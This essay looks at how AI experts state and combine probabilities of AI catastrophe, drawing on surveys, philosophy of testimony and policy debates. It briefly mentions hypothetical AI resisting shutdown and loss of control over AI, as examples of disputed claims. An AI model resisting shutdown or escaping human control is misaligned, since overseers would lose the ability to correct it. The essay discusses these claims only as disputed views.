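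In a conversation about the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, LeCun discussed the fear that someone would switch on an AGI and it would promptly eliminate humanity. He thought "few people really believe in this kind of scenario", according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6 month pause*. But *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be*, a forum post from May of the same year, describes serious concern as the dominant view among experts. The post begins with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

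The obvious source to check was AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%. LeCun was right if believing in a scenario means thinking it likely, especially since the sudden extinction he described is narrower than the outcome the survey asked about. If serious concern starts at 10%, the post was nearly right. Both sides could have cited the survey because neither said how high a probability has to be to count.

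LeCun was less accurate when he described the views of particular people. In *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he claims that neither Bengio nor Hinton gives any significant probability to AI killing everyone, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrects him. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20% that year. An expert who thinks a danger is absurd may well assume that colleagues he respects don't take it seriously either, though one mistake doesn't show that LeCun has a general bias.

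Other claims rely on surveys that asked a different question. MIT Technology Review (2016) claimed in a headline that experts don't consider superintelligent AI a threat. The survey it relied on asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. Someone can think superintelligence is distant and still consider it dangerous. That same year, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely extremely bad outcomes were, and the median answer was 5%.

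A press article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted in April as *AI doomsday projections* (2026) has a similar problem. According to the article, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. AI Impacts' surveys can't confirm or refute this, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance in the long run and still think there is no scientific case that it is imminent.

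People worried about AI can also overinterpret survey results. *If Anyone Builds It* fairly uses the 48% figure to show that concern is widespread, but it then tells readers to treat experts' numbers as reports of "a genuine emergency". Yudkowsky and Soares's site argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be an emergency. That may be right, but the respondents gave probabilities and didn't all draw this conclusion from them. The scientists quoted on the site had all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so they aren't a representative sample of the field.

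Sometimes an expert's own wording shows what a claim about the field is based on. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald quotes an expert who dismisses calls for regulation and adds that nearly "all of the real AI experts I know" agree. The expert openly generalises from his acquaintances, but the word "real" lets him exclude anyone who disagrees.

LeCun avoided all these difficulties in May 2026 when he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive" (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He may be mistaken about AI, but whether his statement is true doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks.

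### Which number to give

Anyone who plans to combine several opinions has good reason to ask for first-order views, to avoid counting some opinions more than once. Listeners also can't get an expert's own reading of the evidence from anybody else.

But a minister may have only one adviser. If Hinton tells her the risk is above 50% and she acts on it, she may be relying on a number he himself wouldn't bet on. When people ask an expert how likely something is, they normally expect to hear what the expert believes, which is the considered credence.

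Many viewers will also assume that a professor on television speaks for the profession. If Ruth gives only her own estimate of 2%, they may think AI researchers in general put the risk at about 2%. She can prevent this by also reporting how her colleagues' estimates are distributed.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *Disagreement, Defeat, and Assertion* (2013) that when many experts disagree persistently, the disagreement often undermines their justification for the views in dispute. If people should assert only what they know or justifiably believe, philosophers often break this rule when they defend controversial theories. Yet nobody at a philosophy conference feels deceived. Goldberg explains this by arguing that the standard for assertion depends partly on what speaker and audience both take for granted, and everyone at the conference knows that the claims are disputed.

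A television audience doesn't share that background. Samir can tell a workshop "these systems will resist shutdown" and his colleagues will understand that he is defending a position. If he says the same thing on the news, many viewers will hear an established result. By Goldberg's reasoning, he should either tell viewers that colleagues dispute the claim or make a weaker one.

In *Expert Trespassing Testimony and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts speaking outside their own subject should make clear that they aren't giving expert testimony when their audience is likely to think they are. In his book *Scientific Testimony* (2022), he adds that people who communicate science should, where feasible, explain what kind of justification a claim has and how strong that justification is.

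It is hard to say who is speaking outside their expertise on AI risk, since no group of experts has a record of judging it accurately. Almost everyone who gives an estimate should therefore say that it is a personal judgement and not a research result.

Ruth could meet all these demands in two sentences: "My own reading of the arguments gives about 2%, but people I respect are much higher, so I'd bet on 6%. About half of my colleagues in a recent survey said 10% or more." If she has time for only one number, it should probably be the 6%, with a brief note that it allows for colleagues who disagree. She should give the 2% if she is answering a survey whose organisers intend to combine the answers.

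### Three experts who all say 12%

Suppose three experts regard one another as peers. From their own reading of the evidence, one puts AI risk at 30% and the other two put it at 3%. They share their estimates, give each equal weight, and all arrive at the average, 12%.

Each of the three experts then tells a listener "12%". All three are sincere and have followed the equal weight view. But the listener hears three experts agree and can't tell that one of them thinks the evidence points to a risk ten times higher than the others do.

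She may also draw the wrong conclusion if she combines what she has heard, as these results show:

| How the listener combines the reports | They report 30%, 3% and 3% | They report 12%, 12% and 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 3% | 12% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6.9% | 12% |
| Multiplicative rule, shared prior of 5% | 13% | 48% |

Only the simple average is the same. The multiplicative rule gives 48% because it counts each report of 12% as a separate reason to go above 5%, although only one of the three experts had found one.

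The listener also can't correct her estimate if one of the experts turns out to be wrong. Suppose the expert at 30% finds a mistake in her reasoning and drops to 3%. All three experts should now say 3%. But if the listener hears only that one expert has withdrawn an estimate of 12%, she has no reason to change her mind, because the other two still say 12%.

Experts can solve this by giving two labelled figures. The first expert says "30% on my own reading, 12% allowing for the other two", and the others each say "3% on my own reading, 12% allowing for the other two". The listener learns that all three would bet on 12% but disagree about the evidence. She can combine their own readings by whichever rule suits the case, and she knows to ask the first expert what the others have missed.

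Hinton's experience shows that two estimates are harder to pass on than one. An interviewer may still leave out which estimate is the expert's own reading of the evidence and which is what the expert would bet on, but if the expert never says, readers can't tell. Surveys could help by asking for the two separately.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Labels are of little use if the numbers mean nothing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made roughly this objection in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from physics and the frequency of small impacts. But nothing like human extinction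 from AI has happened before, and no theory yields a probability for it, so forecasters can only ask people to trust their judgement.

An expert might cite a record of accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be long enough. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster may be exaggerating some risks ten-thousandfold, yet on a standard scoring rule it would take something like a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably that the other was better.

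The number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts should be enough. Nobody makes that many either, so a good record on everyday questions still can't show whether someone is right to put AI risk at 1% rather than one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how estimates across a whole field could converge, as the three experts' did. When organisers reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as in the 2022 tournament, the medians published after one round are an obvious starting point for everyone in the next. The estimates could then move closer together without any new evidence about AI.

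Even a well-founded number can mislead people who aren't used to such figures. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but they want each forecast to come with an account of the evidence and the method, and they want policymakers to ignore bare survey averages. This is good advice, but their claim that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates is more doubtful. A government that leaves AI unrestricted is acting as if the risk were low enough to accept, and unreliable estimates can't establish that either.

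They answer that whoever wants to limit people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence about AI, and it becomes less persuasive as the possible harm from waiting grows. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that governments should also check how those policies would fare if the risk were high.

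As a supporting point, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that anyone who did use the tournament's forecasts should prefer the superforecasters', because specialists tend to forecast worse. The tournament's results up to mid-2025 don't support this claim.

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts many forum users defer to, replied in 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. She is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are but has some sympathy with their argument. She compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours, even though a rumour can be good evidence. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the first IPCC assessment came 94 years later. But the rules also keep out a lot of nonsense, and Cotra suspects that relaxing them would bring vaccine bans sooner than well-designed AI regulation.

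Cotra worries that AI is moving too fast for these rules. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow software developers down. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because participants left or switched tasks to avoid doing their usual work without AI. Still, Cotra hopes that researchers can agree on enough facts to justify serious technical standards in time. AI systems now act on their own in public, so there is much more to test than ten years ago.

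Cotra doesn't defend any particular probability as a basis for law, so her view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it first appears. They mainly disagree about how long governments can safely wait for stronger evidence. An expert who takes both sides seriously would give a probability, call it a judgement, and say which test results would change it, since others can check those results without sharing the expert's priors.

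### Presenting disagreement without an average

Someone writing on behalf of many experts doesn't have to settle on one figure. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues printed five experts' answers separately and reported that three had said no. Readers could see the split and the reasons for it, but not how confident each expert was, because someone who puts the risk at 4% and someone who puts it at 0.01% might both answer no.

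The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, treats loss of control over AI in a similar way on a larger scale. It describes a range of expert opinion without averaging it into one probability. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because they would be so severe. The report traces the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, so a minister can ask her own advisers about each.

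A word such as "implausible" is vague, since one reader may take it to mean a 5% chance and another a one-in-a-million chance. Adding the distribution of answers from a survey, such as AI Impacts' from 2024, would fix this without hiding the disagreement.
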